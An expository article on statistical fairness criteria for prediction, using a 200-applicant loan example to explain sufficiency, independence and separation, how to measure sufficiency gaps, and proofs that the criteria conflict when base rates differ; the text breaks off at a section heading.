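# The sufficiency criterion of fairness in prediction: what it requires and when to prefer it to independence or separation

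## The three criteria and how they differ

Since the 1960s, researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of whether a score is fair to different groups, and most are versions of sufficiency, independence or separation. A score satisfies sufficiency when people who receive the same score have the same average outcome, whatever group they belong to. Independence, better known as demographic parity, requires the same distribution of scores in every group. Separation, better known as equalised odds, requires the same distribution of scores in every group among people with the same outcome. A score can satisfy one of these criteria exactly and miss the other two by a wide margin.

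### A lender and 200 applicants

A lender wants to know which applicants will repay. The outcome, Y, is 1 if an applicant repays and 0 if they default. The lender uses a formula to turn each applicant's features, X, such as income and credit history, into a single number, the score S = f(X). The lender then makes a decision, D, typically by approving everyone whose score is above a threshold. The group, A, is the social category, such as race or sex, across which we check fairness. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome occurs, here the share who repay.

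Groups can fare differently even if the formula doesn't include A. Many features correlate slightly with group membership, and together they can predict it almost as well as asking directly would. The tests are therefore based on the score's results across groups rather than its inputs.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and each receives a score of 0.8 or 0.2. In group 1, 50 people score 0.8 and 50 score 0.2. In group 2, 20 people score 0.8 and 80 score 0.2. In both groups, 80% of the people who score 0.8 would repay if approved, as would 20% of those who score 0.2. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.8 and refuses everyone who scores 0.2. We assume that we know how the refused applicants would have behaved, although a real lender could not know this.

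| | Group 1: repay | Group 1: default | Group 2: repay | Group 2: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8 (approve) | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Score 0.2 (refuse) | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

The base rate is 50% in group 1 and 32% in group 2.

### Predictive rates and error rates

Each group has its own two-by-two table, with decisions in the rows and outcomes in the columns. Row percentages show how people who received the same decision turned out. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay, and the false omission rate (FOR) is the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. Column percentages show what the lender decided for people with the same outcome. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves. The false negative rate is the share of repayers whom the lender refuses, and the true positive rate is the share of repayers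 whom it approves.

| Rate | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| PPV | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| FOR | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/68 = 5.9% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/32 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

The denominators are easy to mix up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the false positive rate as wrong positive predictions divided by all positive predictions, but that is the false discovery rate (1 minus PPV). In the lender's case, dividing by approvals gives 20% in both groups and hides the gap between their false positive rates, 20% and 5.9%.

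The word "positive" is also confusing, because its meaning depends on what the score predicts. Here it means repayment, so a false negative is a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly denied a loan. When a score predicts default or rearrest, "positive" means that bad outcome, and the person treated wrongly is the false positive, who was predicted to default or be rearrested but would not have been.

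### Three definitions

To check sufficiency, the lender takes one score at a time and compares the groups within it. Among applicants with 0.8, 80% repay in either group, and among applicants with 0.2, 20% do. Once the lender knows the score, learning the applicant's group would not change the forecast. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, write the condition as

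E[Y | S, A] = E[Y | S],

where E stands for an average and the bar means "given". The left side is the average outcome among people with a certain score in a certain group, and the right side is the average among everyone with that score. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, write Y ⊥ A | S, meaning that outcome and group are statistically independent given the score. For a yes-or-no outcome the two statements are equivalent, because the average of Y is simply the probability that Y equals 1. For an outcome such as a sum of money, the version with averages demands less, since the spread around the average may still differ between groups.

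For a yes-or-no decision, sufficiency requires equal PPV and equal FOR across groups, and the lender's rule has both. As *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) explains, under sufficiency a score means the same in both groups. The score need not match the actual rate of the outcome, so sufficiency would still hold if the lender had labeled the files "gold" and "grey" instead of 0.8 and 0.2.

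Independence requires the score to be statistically independent of group membership (S ⊥ A), regardless of the outcome. For a decision, this means equal approval rates across groups. The lender violates independence because it approves 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The argument for the criterion is that every group has an equal claim to the good in question, so differences in recorded outcomes do not justify differences in access.

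The definition of independence doesn't mention repayment, and this has two odd consequences. First, a lender who could predict repayment perfectly would violate independence, because it would approve 50 people in group 1 and 32 in group 2. Hardt (2017) listed this among the criterion's drawbacks in *CS 294*, a Berkeley lecture course. Second, a lender can satisfy independence while choosing borrowers carelessly in one group. Suppose it approves the 20 high scorers in group 2 and draws 20 names from group 1 by lot. Approval rates are equal at 20%, but 16 of the 20 borrowers from group 2 repay and only about 10 of the 20 from group 1. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a company that hires at the same rate in two groups, but carefully in one and carelessly in the other. They point out that the carelessly hired group then acquires a bad track record through no fault of its own.

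Like sufficiency, separation uses the outcome, but it conditions on the outcome rather than on the score: S ⊥ A | Y. It naturally matters to an applicant who knows she will repay and wonders whether her chance of a loan depends on her group. In the example it does. The lender approves 80% of the repayers in group 1 and 50% of those in group 2. Among people who will default, the approval rates are 20% and 5.9%. Both kinds of error favour group 1, whose repayers are refused less often and whose defaulters are approved more often. This happens even though each score corresponds to the same repayment rate in both groups. In group 2, 80 of the 100 people have the low score. A fifth of them repay, and these 16 people make up half of the group's repayers.

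Separation allows approval rates to differ between groups as long as the differences result from different outcomes, and it uses the outcome to measure a person's claim to approval. It focuses on who is harmed by the lender's mistakes. A lender that predicted every outcome perfectly would satisfy both separation and sufficiency.

Sufficiency and separation use the same three quantities, but sufficiency conditions on the score and separation on the outcome. The lender knows the score when making the decision, while nobody knows the outcome until later, so sufficiency has a practical advantage for the lender, though not obviously a moral one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the maxim that like cases should be treated alike does not settle the choice between them, because people can be alike in their scores or in what they go on to do.

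### The price of switching criteria

The same 200 files show what the lender would have to do to satisfy the other two criteria while keeping the score. To equalize approval rates, it could approve 35 people in each group. It would then turn away 15 applicants in group 1 with a score of 0.8, while approving all 20 applicants in group 2 with that score and 15 with a score of 0.2. Among those approved, 80% would repay in group 1 and about 54% in group 2.

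To equalize error rates, the lender could approve 34 randomly chosen high scorers out of the 50 in group 1, and all 20 high scorers plus 7 randomly chosen low scorers in group 2. On average, the true positive rate is then about 54% in both groups and the false positive rate about 14%. Of the approved applicants, 80% repay in group 1 and 64% in group 2. In both schemes the score still satisfies sufficiency because it hasn't changed, but the approvals no longer do, because approved applicants repay at different rates in the two groups. Both schemes also require the lender to treat people with identical scores differently.

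These numbers were chosen to make the criteria diverge, but a model trained in the ordinary way can show much the same pattern. *Group Fairness Metrics*, an online teaching text, fits a logistic regression model to an invented set of hiring records. The model selects 15% of women, 23% of men and 11% of non-binary applicants, so independence fails. It misses 26%, 19% and 36% respectively of the applicants whom the records mark as hired, so separation fails. Yet its PPV is 77%, 81% and 82%, and about 95% of its rejections are correct in every group, so sufficiency nearly holds. The records are invented, and the PPV for non-binary applicants is based on only eleven selections, nine of them correct, so the exercise illustrates the pattern but is not evidence about real hiring.

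When base rates differ between groups, as they do for the lender and in most other cases, an informative but imperfect score for a yes-or-no outcome can satisfy at most one of the three criteria.

None of the three criteria can show why group 2 repays less often. Anyone with the eight counts in the lender's table can check all three, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan call such criteria observational. The counts would be the same whether group 2's lower repayment came from this lender's own past conduct or from inequalities it had no part in.

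### Names

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The names independence, separation and sufficiency, as a set, date from the late 2010s and come from a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. In September 2017 Hardt was still teaching the criteria as "demographic parity", "positive rate parity" and "predictive value parity", but a year later Liu and colleagues cited a draft of the textbook for the present terms. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) still uses the scheme as the foundation for its work on outcomes with more than two values.

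| Criterion | Other names | Looser relatives |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Demographic parity, statistical parity, group fairness | Conditional statistical parity: equal approval rates among people who share a chosen trait, such as education |
| Separation | Equalised odds, error-rate balance, conditional procedure accuracy, positive rate parity | Equal opportunity: equal true positive rates only. Predictive equality: equal false positive rates only |
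| Sufficiency | Conditional use accuracy, predictive value parity, equal calibration | Equal PPV only. The Cleary model: a linear version from research on admission tests in the 1960s |

"Calibration" and "predictive parity" are each used in more than one sense. "Calibration" sometimes means sufficiency, and sometimes the stronger condition that in every group the outcome rate at score s equals s. Liu and colleagues reserve the word for the stronger condition, whose full name is calibration within groups. The lender's score meets that condition, because 80% of people with a score of 0.8 repay, but the "gold" and "grey" labels would not. "Predictive parity" can mean equal PPV together with equal FOR, which is sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision. The dictionary of criteria at the end of *Classification* lists it only as a relaxation of sufficiency, while *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*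 (2026) lists it as a synonym. A claim that a score "satisfies predictive parity" may therefore cover half of the table's rows or all of them.

### The open question

By the 1970s, researchers on educational and employment tests had worked out closely related versions of all three criteria and had noticed that they conflict. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, recount how this work faded by the end of the decade, leaving little clarity about when to prefer one notion of fairness to another. The argument revived in 2016, when journalists and the maker of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending, judged the score by different criteria. Both sides could compute their rates correctly and still disagree about which rates matter. A lender with the table above faces the same choice. It can equalize the repayment rate among approved applicants,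 the overall approval rate, or the approval rate among applicants who will repay, and it needs a reason for choosing one over the others.

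## What sufficiency requires and what it leaves open

A lender that equalizes repayment rates across groups at each score satisfies sufficiency. The criterion constrains only average outcomes among people with the same score, and only for groups specified in advance. A lender can meet it with a score that is too high for everyone, or with one that ignores most of the applicant's file.

### Equal averages, equal distributions and calibration

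For a yes-or-no outcome such as repayment, equal averages across groups at each score guarantee that outcome and group are independent given the score (Y ⊥ A | S), but for an outcome such as cost, they do not. Suppose an insurer charges every driver a premium of 100. In one group, each driver costs the insurer exactly 100 a year. In the other, half the drivers cost nothing and half cost 200. The average cost is 100 in both groups, so the premium passes the test of averages. Group membership is still informative, because the chance that a driver costs more than 150 is zero in the first group and 50% in the second. Full independence holds exactly when the score passes the test of averages for every such yes-or-no question about the outcome.

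In *Balance and Fairness Through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026) choose the weaker condition for premiums. They argue that people who pay the same premium should receive the same amount from the insurer on average, whatever their group. This condition suits a company with a large portfolio, where gains and losses on single policies cancel out. If a few claims of 200 could ruin a small insurer, it would also have reason to look at the spread of claims.

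Calibration within groups is a separate requirement that the average outcome match the score within each group. The premium of 100 meets it even though the two groups' costs are distributed differently. A score can also fail it when the groups' outcome distributions match, as would happen if the lender from the earlier example changed its scores of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.4.

| Example | Equal averages | Full independence | Calibration within groups |
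|---|---|---|---|
| Loan files scored 0.8 and 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same files scored 0.9 and 0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Premium of 100 for both groups of drivers | Yes | No | Yes |

### Repairing the labels

In the second row of the table, the only problem is that the scores don't match repayment rates, and the lender can fix this by replacing each score with the repayment rate of the people who have it. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan prove that this always works for a yes-or-no outcome. Let ℓ(s) = E[Y | S = s] be the average outcome at the old score s, and let ℓ(s) be the new score. Because the old score satisfies sufficiency, the average outcome at s is ℓ(s) in each group. Members of one group with the new score t may have had different old scores, but the group's average outcome at each of those scores was t, so their combined average is also t. The new score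 is therefore calibrated within groups.

The repair works because the same list of new labels applies to both groups. If a score of 0.9 meant an 80% chance of repayment in one group and 60% in the other, the lender would need a separate list for each group and would have to know each applicant's group to choose the right one.

Relabelling can correct some scores that satisfy sufficiency but are misleading at face value. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give the extreme case of a score equal to 1 minus the true risk. Anyone who read it as the risk itself would detain the safest defendants and release the most dangerous.

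Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that sufficiency and calibration within groups are essentially equivalent. Stewart (2022), in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment*, disagrees for a mathematical reason and a moral one. The mathematical reason is that, when base rates differ, an imperfect score that satisfies sufficiency can still give people with the same outcome the same average score in every group, but an imperfect calibrated score cannot. (Relabelling the scores with different numbers changes their averages.) For the moral reason, suppose that half the people with a risk score of 0.8 reoffend in every racial group. Nobody is worse off than a person of another race with the same score, but they all look more dangerous than they are, and Stewart thinks they may have a complaint. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, suggests that fairness between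 groups may require only that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in every group, and that calibration adds a requirement of accuracy.

A mismatch between scores and actual rates matters more when people read the scores as probabilities. Suppose half of the people who score 0.8 reoffend. A judge who takes 0.8 to mean an 80% chance of reoffending will detain people she would have released had she known the actual rate. She makes this mistake in every group, but more often in a group where more people have that score. A lender that sets its threshold by checking past repayment at each score will make the same decisions whatever numbers are used as scores.

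### Scores that ignore most of the file

A score can satisfy sufficiency, and even be calibrated, without being informative. The crudest example gives everyone the base rate of their group. In the lender's case, all of group 1 would score 0.5 and all of group 2 would score 0.32. This score is calibrated because 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2 repay. It satisfies sufficiency because sufficiency compares groups only at scores that members of both receive, and here there are none. With a threshold of 0.4, the lender would approve all of group 1, including its 50 defaulters, and refuse all of group 2, including the 32 people who would have repaid. Liu and colleagues call this score "pathological". Stewart observes that a risk score of this kind can rate a person who will not reoffend as a higher risk than a person who will, simply because the first belongs to a group with a higher base rate.

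Many less obvious scores have the same defect to a smaller degree. Let Φ(X) be any coarsened version of the features, such as the applicant's district in place of the whole file. Define the score as

S = E[Y | Φ(X), A],

the average outcome among people in the same group with the same coarsened features. Liu and colleagues show that every score of this kind satisfies sufficiency and is calibrated within groups. The proof rests on the tower property of averages: averaging within small cells, and then averaging those results over a larger cell with the right weights, gives the average of the larger cell. Φ(X) and A together determine S, so everyone in a small cell, with the same Φ(X) and A, also has the same S. Hence

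E[Y | S, A] = E[ E[Y | Φ(X), A] | S, A ] = E[ S | S, A ] = S.

The first step uses the tower property, the second uses the definition of S, and the third holds because the average of S among people who share the same S is S. Averaging over the groups also gives E[Y | S] = S. Both sides of the sufficiency condition therefore equal S, which completes the proof.

S ranges from the best forecast that the features and the group allow, when Φ keeps the whole file, to the base rate, when Φ discards everything. The proof holds however much Φ discards, even if the lender discards more in one group than in another, but the lender must recompute the averages after coarsening. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that cutting a finished score into "approve" and "refuse", by contrast, generally destroys sufficiency.

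A lender can use this freedom to hide redlining, which means refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods and which American banks used against Black residents. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank whose scores are calibrated even though it bases them on zip code alone. The 200 loan files can show how this works if we suppose that the applicants live in two districts. We will call a file strong if it scored 0.8 and weak if it scored 0.2.

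| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Share with strong files | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 60% | 56% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 10% | 26% |

The percentages are the same for both groups within each district. The lender now uses only the address, giving a score of 0.56 to everyone in the North and 0.26 to everyone in the South, and approves those above 0.5. An auditor who compares outcomes at each score finds the same rate for both groups, 56% at the higher score and 26% at the lower, so the scores satisfy sufficiency. But the approval rate has risen from 50% to 80% for group 1 and stayed at 20% for group 2. Eight members of group 2 with strong files lose their loans because they live in the South, while 32 members of group 1 with weak files gain loans because they live in the North.

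The scheme costs the lender money. With the full files, it approved 70 people and 56 repaid. Now it approves 100, and still only 56 repay. If it has money for just 70 loans and picks borrowers at random from the North, group 2 gets about 14 loans instead of 20, and about 39 of the 70 borrowers repay. A lender that cares only about profit would therefore use the credit histories it has. A lender might ignore them out of prejudice, but one that had never bothered to collect them would produce the same table.

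Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, describe a similar case in which the decision maker makes only one group's scores less precise. An official wants to release every white defendant while appearing neutral, so he detains anyone of either race whose score is above 30%. In both racial groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. The official uses prior arrests and other information to sort Black defendants into groups with a 10%, 20% or 40% risk of reoffending, but he gives every white defendant a score of 20%. He therefore detains only Black defendants, even though Black and white defendants reoffend equally often at 20%, the one score they share.

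Blurring helps the white defendants here because their average risk is below the threshold for detention, but it harms loan applicants whose average score is below the threshold for a loan. If the lender kept the scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for group 1 and gave everyone in group 2 a score of 0.32, it would refuse all of group 2 and its scores would still be calibrated. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues also describe a general method of blurring, which is to add random noise to the favoured group's risk estimates and then fit the noisy estimates to the actual outcomes. Adding more noise moves the fitted scores closer to the group's average.

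They conclude that an auditor cannot tell from scores and outcomes alone whether someone designed a score to discriminate. She also needs the features. In the district example, she could compare people who all scored 0.26 and find that those with strong files repay four times as often as the rest, which would show that the lender had ignored information that predicts repayment.

### Race, sex and their combinations

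A score can also satisfy sufficiency for each of two ways of dividing the population but violate it for the groups formed by combining them. Suppose each cell of the next table contains 100 people and all 400 have a score of 0.5. Each percentage is the share of people in that cell who have the outcome.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Race 2 | 40% | 60% | 50% |
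| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Audits by race and by sex find 50% in every row and column, so the score is calibrated for each race and each sex. But it is ten points too low for women of race 1 and men of race 2, and ten points too high for everyone else.

Stewart connects this pattern with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, which Kimberlé Crenshaw discussed when she introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989. General Motors hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job in a later round of layoffs by seniority. Five of them sued. The court allowed a claim of race discrimination or of sex discrimination but not of the two combined, and it noted that the company had employed women before 1964, although those women were white.

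Sufficiency for the combinations of race and sex does guarantee sufficiency for race and for sex separately. If all four combinations have the same outcome rate at a given score, any group formed by merging them has that rate too. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan treat several protected categories as a single attribute with one value for each combination, though they add that this does not capture the distinctive disadvantages that people in several such categories face.

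Stewart proves that sufficiency can hold in every possible grouping only if no two people with different outcomes share a score. If one person who repays and one who defaults both have a score of 0.8, and each is treated as a group of one, the repayment rates at 0.8 are 100% and 0%. Any tolerance below 100 percentage points still rules this out. Somebody therefore has to decide which groups count, even for multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group of a large, overlapping collection.

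### Leaving group membership out of the inputs

Many people would also require that the predictor not use race or sex. Sometimes a predictor cannot satisfy both this rule and sufficiency. In Hedden's example, everyone in room A has a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, and everyone in room B has one that lands heads 30% of the time. The coins are unlabeled, so the room is the only clue to how a person's coin will land. A predictor that ignores the room cannot tell people apart, so whatever score it gives, people in room A with that score will get heads less often than people in room B with the same score. Calibration within groups requires giving everyone in room A a score of 0.1 and everyone in room B a score of 0.3.

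This is the base-rate score again. It looked bad when used by the lender, who had credit histories and discarded them. For the coins, it is the best forecast anyone can make, because nobody has any further information about them. The sufficiency criterion does not distinguish between the two cases.

Hedden accepts that this may be a real dilemma in which any choice is unfair in some way. If only one of the requirements is necessary for fairness, he is inclined to give up the ban on using group membership. Collecting more information is often the better response. If each coin came with a label stating its bias, a predictor could read the label, ignore the room and satisfy both requirements.

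More information helps a score satisfy sufficiency only if it is the right kind of information. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019) give two examples in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*. In their first example, race is related to loan repayment only through the applicant's credit rating, so a score based on the rating satisfies sufficiency without using race. In their second, an advertiser wants to find programmers from their browsing history. Programmers of either sex are equally likely to visit a technical website, but more men than women are programmers. Suppose that 20% of men and 5% of women are programmers, and that 80% of programmers and 10% of other people visit the site. Among visitors, about 67% of the men and 30% of the women are programmers. Sex therefore still helps predict who is a programmer after the visit is taken into account, and Baer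 and colleagues find that no useful score in this case satisfies sufficiency unless it encodes sex.

Something similar happens with the COMPAS reoffending score, which does not use sex as an input. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel find that fewer than 50% of women with a score of seven reoffend, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a seven reoffend about as often as men with a five. A court that applied one threshold to these scores would detain some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses separate tools for women and men, and its Supreme Court accepted this in *State v. Loomis* (2016) on the ground that it promotes accuracy. The defendant had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not rule on whether the practice violates equal protection.

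European insurers do not have this option because they have had to offer women and men the same premiums since December 2012. Denuit and colleagues point out that a premium that meets their criterion for a given trait generally has to depend on that trait. They therefore apply the criterion only to traits that insurers may legally use.

### Measuring the sufficiency gap

Real scores never satisfy sufficiency exactly, so an auditor needs to know how far off they are. Liu and colleagues define the sufficiency gap as

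E[ | E[Y | S] − E[Y | S, A] | ],

the average distance between the outcome rate at a person's score and the rate at that score in the person's own group. In the example of race and sex, the gap is 0 for race, 0 for sex and 0.1 for the combinations.

To estimate it, they take people whose records were not used to train the score and sort them by score into ten bins of width 0.1. In each bin they compute the outcome rate for everyone and for each group. For each person, they take the absolute difference between the overall rate in that person's bin and the rate for that person's group in the same bin. The estimate is the average of these differences over all the people.

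The measured gap depends on the number of bins, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If the auditor put all 200 of the lender's applicants into one bin, she would find repayment rates of 50% in one group and 32% in the other, against 41% overall, and would report a gap of 0.09. With separate bins for scores of 0.8 and 0.2, she would correctly report a gap of zero. Wide bins mix people with different scores, and if the mix differs between groups, the auditor can find a gap even when the score satisfies sufficiency.

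Narrow bins contain few people, so their observed outcome rates can differ substantially from the true rates by chance. Suppose the true outcome rate in a bin is 50%. With 1,000 members of a group in the bin, the observed rate will differ from the true rate by a little over 1 percentage point on average. With ten members, it will differ by about 12 points. These errors do not cancel across bins, because the gap adds up absolute differences. A score that satisfies sufficiency perfectly will therefore show a positive gap in a small sample.

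Liu and colleagues had this difficulty with the Broward County data, which cover 7,214 people, compared with 48,842 in the census data they also used. Some bins held so few people that they switched to eight bins with roughly equal numbers of people. They used a fifth of the records, about 1,440 people, for testing, which leaves about 180 in each bin. A group that made up a tenth of the population would have about 18 members per bin, and at a true rate of 50% its observed rates would be off by about 9 percentage points on average. They estimate the gap between women and men in these data at about 0.03, or 3 percentage points, and noise would hide a difference of that size for a group with only 18 members per bin.

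Small groups also have little effect on the average gap. If a tenth of the population has an outcome rate 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's at every score, the average gap is only 0.036, because the overall rate is close to the majority's. Liu and colleagues also define a gap for each group, which would be 0.18 for the minority in this example. They also plot each group's outcome rates with 95% confidence intervals and look for overlap, but a small group's intervals are wide and may overlap with the others even when the true rates are far apart.

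*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a different estimate, with 20 bins that each hold the same number of people. In each bin it takes the covariance between outcome and group, which for two groups is the difference between their outcome rates multiplied by both groups' shares of the bin. It then averages the covariances with their signs kept, so random errors in different bins can cancel out, but so can real differences. If one group has a higher outcome rate than the other at low scores and a lower one at high scores, the estimate can be zero even though the score violates sufficiency in every bin.

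## Proofs that sufficiency conflicts with the other two criteria

When two groups have different base rates, no score can satisfy both sufficiency and independence, and only a perfect predictor can satisfy both sufficiency and separation. The proofs use little more than averages, and we can check each step on the lender's 200 files.

### Sufficiency and independence

Let f(s) be the share of people with score s who repay. Under sufficiency, f(s) is the same in both groups, so a group's base rate is the average of f over its members' scores. In group 1, half the applicants have a score at which 80% repay and half have a score at which 20% repay, so the base rate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. In group 2, 20% have the first score and 80% have the second, so the base rate is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. Independence requires the same mix of scores in both groups, which under sufficiency would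 make the base rates equal. If the base rates differ, no score can satisfy both sufficiency and independence.

Even perfect prediction violates independence, as we saw earlier. Giving everyone the same score satisfies independence but violates sufficiency, because 50% of one group and 32% of the other repay at that score. The argument also works for outcomes such as sums of money and for any number of groups.

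If the score is calibrated within groups, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the lender's average scores differ by 18 points. To make them equal, the lender would have to misstate the average risk of at least one group, for example by scoring group 1 nine points too low on average and group 2 nine points too high.

### Calibration and separation

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved the best-known conflict in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. It is between calibration within groups and a weak form of separation, which requires only that people with the same outcome have the same average score in every group.

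Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who have the outcome, and y the average score of the rest. The group's overall average is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this equal to p, because the scores of the people in each group add up to the number of them who have the outcome. Hence

px + (1 − p)y = p.

In group 1, repayers have an average score of 0.68 and defaulters 0.32, so the group's average score is 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.5. In group 2, repayers average 0.50 and defaulters about 0.235, so the group's average score is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.235 ≈ 0.32.

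Now suppose that x and y are the same in both groups, while the base rates are p₁ and p₂. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

(p₁ − p₂)(x − y) = p₁ − p₂.

If the base rates differ, dividing by their difference gives x − y = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so x must be 1 and y must be 0. Everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the equation puts no limit on x and y, and even a score that gives everyone the base rate meets all the conditions.

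This proof starts from calibration, which is stronger than sufficiency. Matsui Smola and Smola extend it to sufficiency by using the relabelling from the previous section, which makes the score calibrated. Relabelling also preserves full separation, because people with equal old scores get equal new ones. The relabelled score must then be perfect, so the original score must have sorted people perfectly, whatever numbers it used. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan had already proved the conflict, but they assumed that every combination of group, score and outcome occurs. The newer proof doesn't need that assumption.

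In *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) replace calibration with a weaker condition, Base Rate Tracking, which requires the average score minus the base rate to be the same in every group. If a lender added 0.1 to every calibrated score, the new scores would satisfy this condition but would no longer be calibrated. Because the difference is the same in every group, it cancels in the subtraction, so x − y is still 1 and the conflict remains.

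They also state, incorrectly and without printing a proof, that the result holds if the *ratio* of average score to base rate is the same in every group. A counterexample is a test that detects half of all cases in each group, produces no false alarms, and gives a score of 1 for a detection and 0 otherwise. The average score is then half the base rate in each group, and the error rates are equal across groups, whatever the base rates are. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) use a seven-person example of this kind, with base rates of 2/3 and 1/2, for a different purpose in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*.

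### How large the violation must be

The equations also show how far a calibrated score must be from separation. The lender's average score for repayers is 0.18 higher in group 1 than in group 2, and its average score for defaulters is about 0.085 higher. The average of these two gaps, weighted by the shares of repayers and defaulters in group 2, is 0.32 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 0.085, or about 0.115. Matsui Smola and Smola's algebra shows that this weighted gap always equals the difference in base rates times the sum of group 1's two average errors, (1 − x) + y. Here that is 0.18 × 0.64.

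The conflict is therefore mild when base rates are close or predictions are good. With the same errors in group 1 and base rates only two percentage points apart, the weighted gap would be about 0.013. Liu and colleagues derive a related lower bound on the separation gap for scores trained in the ordinary way.

Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measure violations of all three criteria on one scale, mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The violation of independence is the information that group membership gives about the score. The violation of sufficiency is what group membership adds about the outcome once we know the score, and the violation of separation is what it adds about the score once we know the outcome. Rearranging an equation in their proof gives

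independence violation + sufficiency violation = separation violation + information about the outcome from group membership.

For the lender, the equation in bits is 0.073 + 0 = 0.049 + 0.024. The last term is positive when base rates differ, so the two violations on the left cannot both be zero. This result restates the first theorem and adds a minimum size for the total violation.

Benger and Ligett also study the lowest sufficiency violation that any predictor can reach at each level of separation violation. If group membership adds no information about the outcome beyond what the features provide, these lowest violations form a convex curve, so near the end where sufficiency holds exactly, allowing a small sufficiency violation can improve separation by a relatively large amount. If the features provide less information about group membership than the outcome does, no predictor satisfies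 sufficiency. Hedden's unlabeled coins, with the room hidden from the predictor, are an extreme case of this.

### Chouldechova's identity

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives a separate proof for yes-or-no decisions. The paper studies "predictive parity", meaning equal PPV alone.

In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p(1 − FNR) of the members and false positives make up (1 − p)FPR. Among people classified positive, the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal gives

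(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV,

and therefore

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

For group 1, the right side is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group 2, it is 0.471 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.059. These match the false positive rates of 20% and 5.9% that we counted directly from the lender's table.

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups, and the false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p). In the Broward County data that Chouldechova used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so p/(1 − p) is about 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. A cut-off that gave both groups the same PPV and false negative rate would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants.

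The identity has two exceptions, a decision with no true positives and one with no false positives. For example, a test that detects half of the cases in each group and produces no false positives has a PPV of 100% and the same error rates in every group. It still violates full sufficiency, because missed cases make up a larger share of the negative results in the group with the higher base rate.

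The identity applies to one decision at one cut-off. A calibrated score can have unequal PPVs at a cut-off, because the scores above it may be distributed differently in each group. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* illustrates that a calibrated score can also yield a decision with equal error rates, because calibration is a property of the score and the error rates are properties of the decision.

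### What the proofs assume

| Criteria in conflict | Outcome | Exceptions when base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency and independence | Any | None |
| Calibration and equal average scores among people with the same outcome | Yes or no | Perfect prediction |
| Sufficiency and full separation | Yes or no | Perfect sorting, whatever the labels |
| Equal PPV and equal error rates | Yes or no | No false positives, or no true positives |

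None of these proofs depends on the method that produced the score. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies to human judges as much as to algorithms. The proofs hold whether or not the predictor uses group membership, and Kleinberg and colleagues' result holds even if the predictor has the exact risk for every combination of features. More data can ease the conflict only by improving the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

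### Equalizing one kind of error

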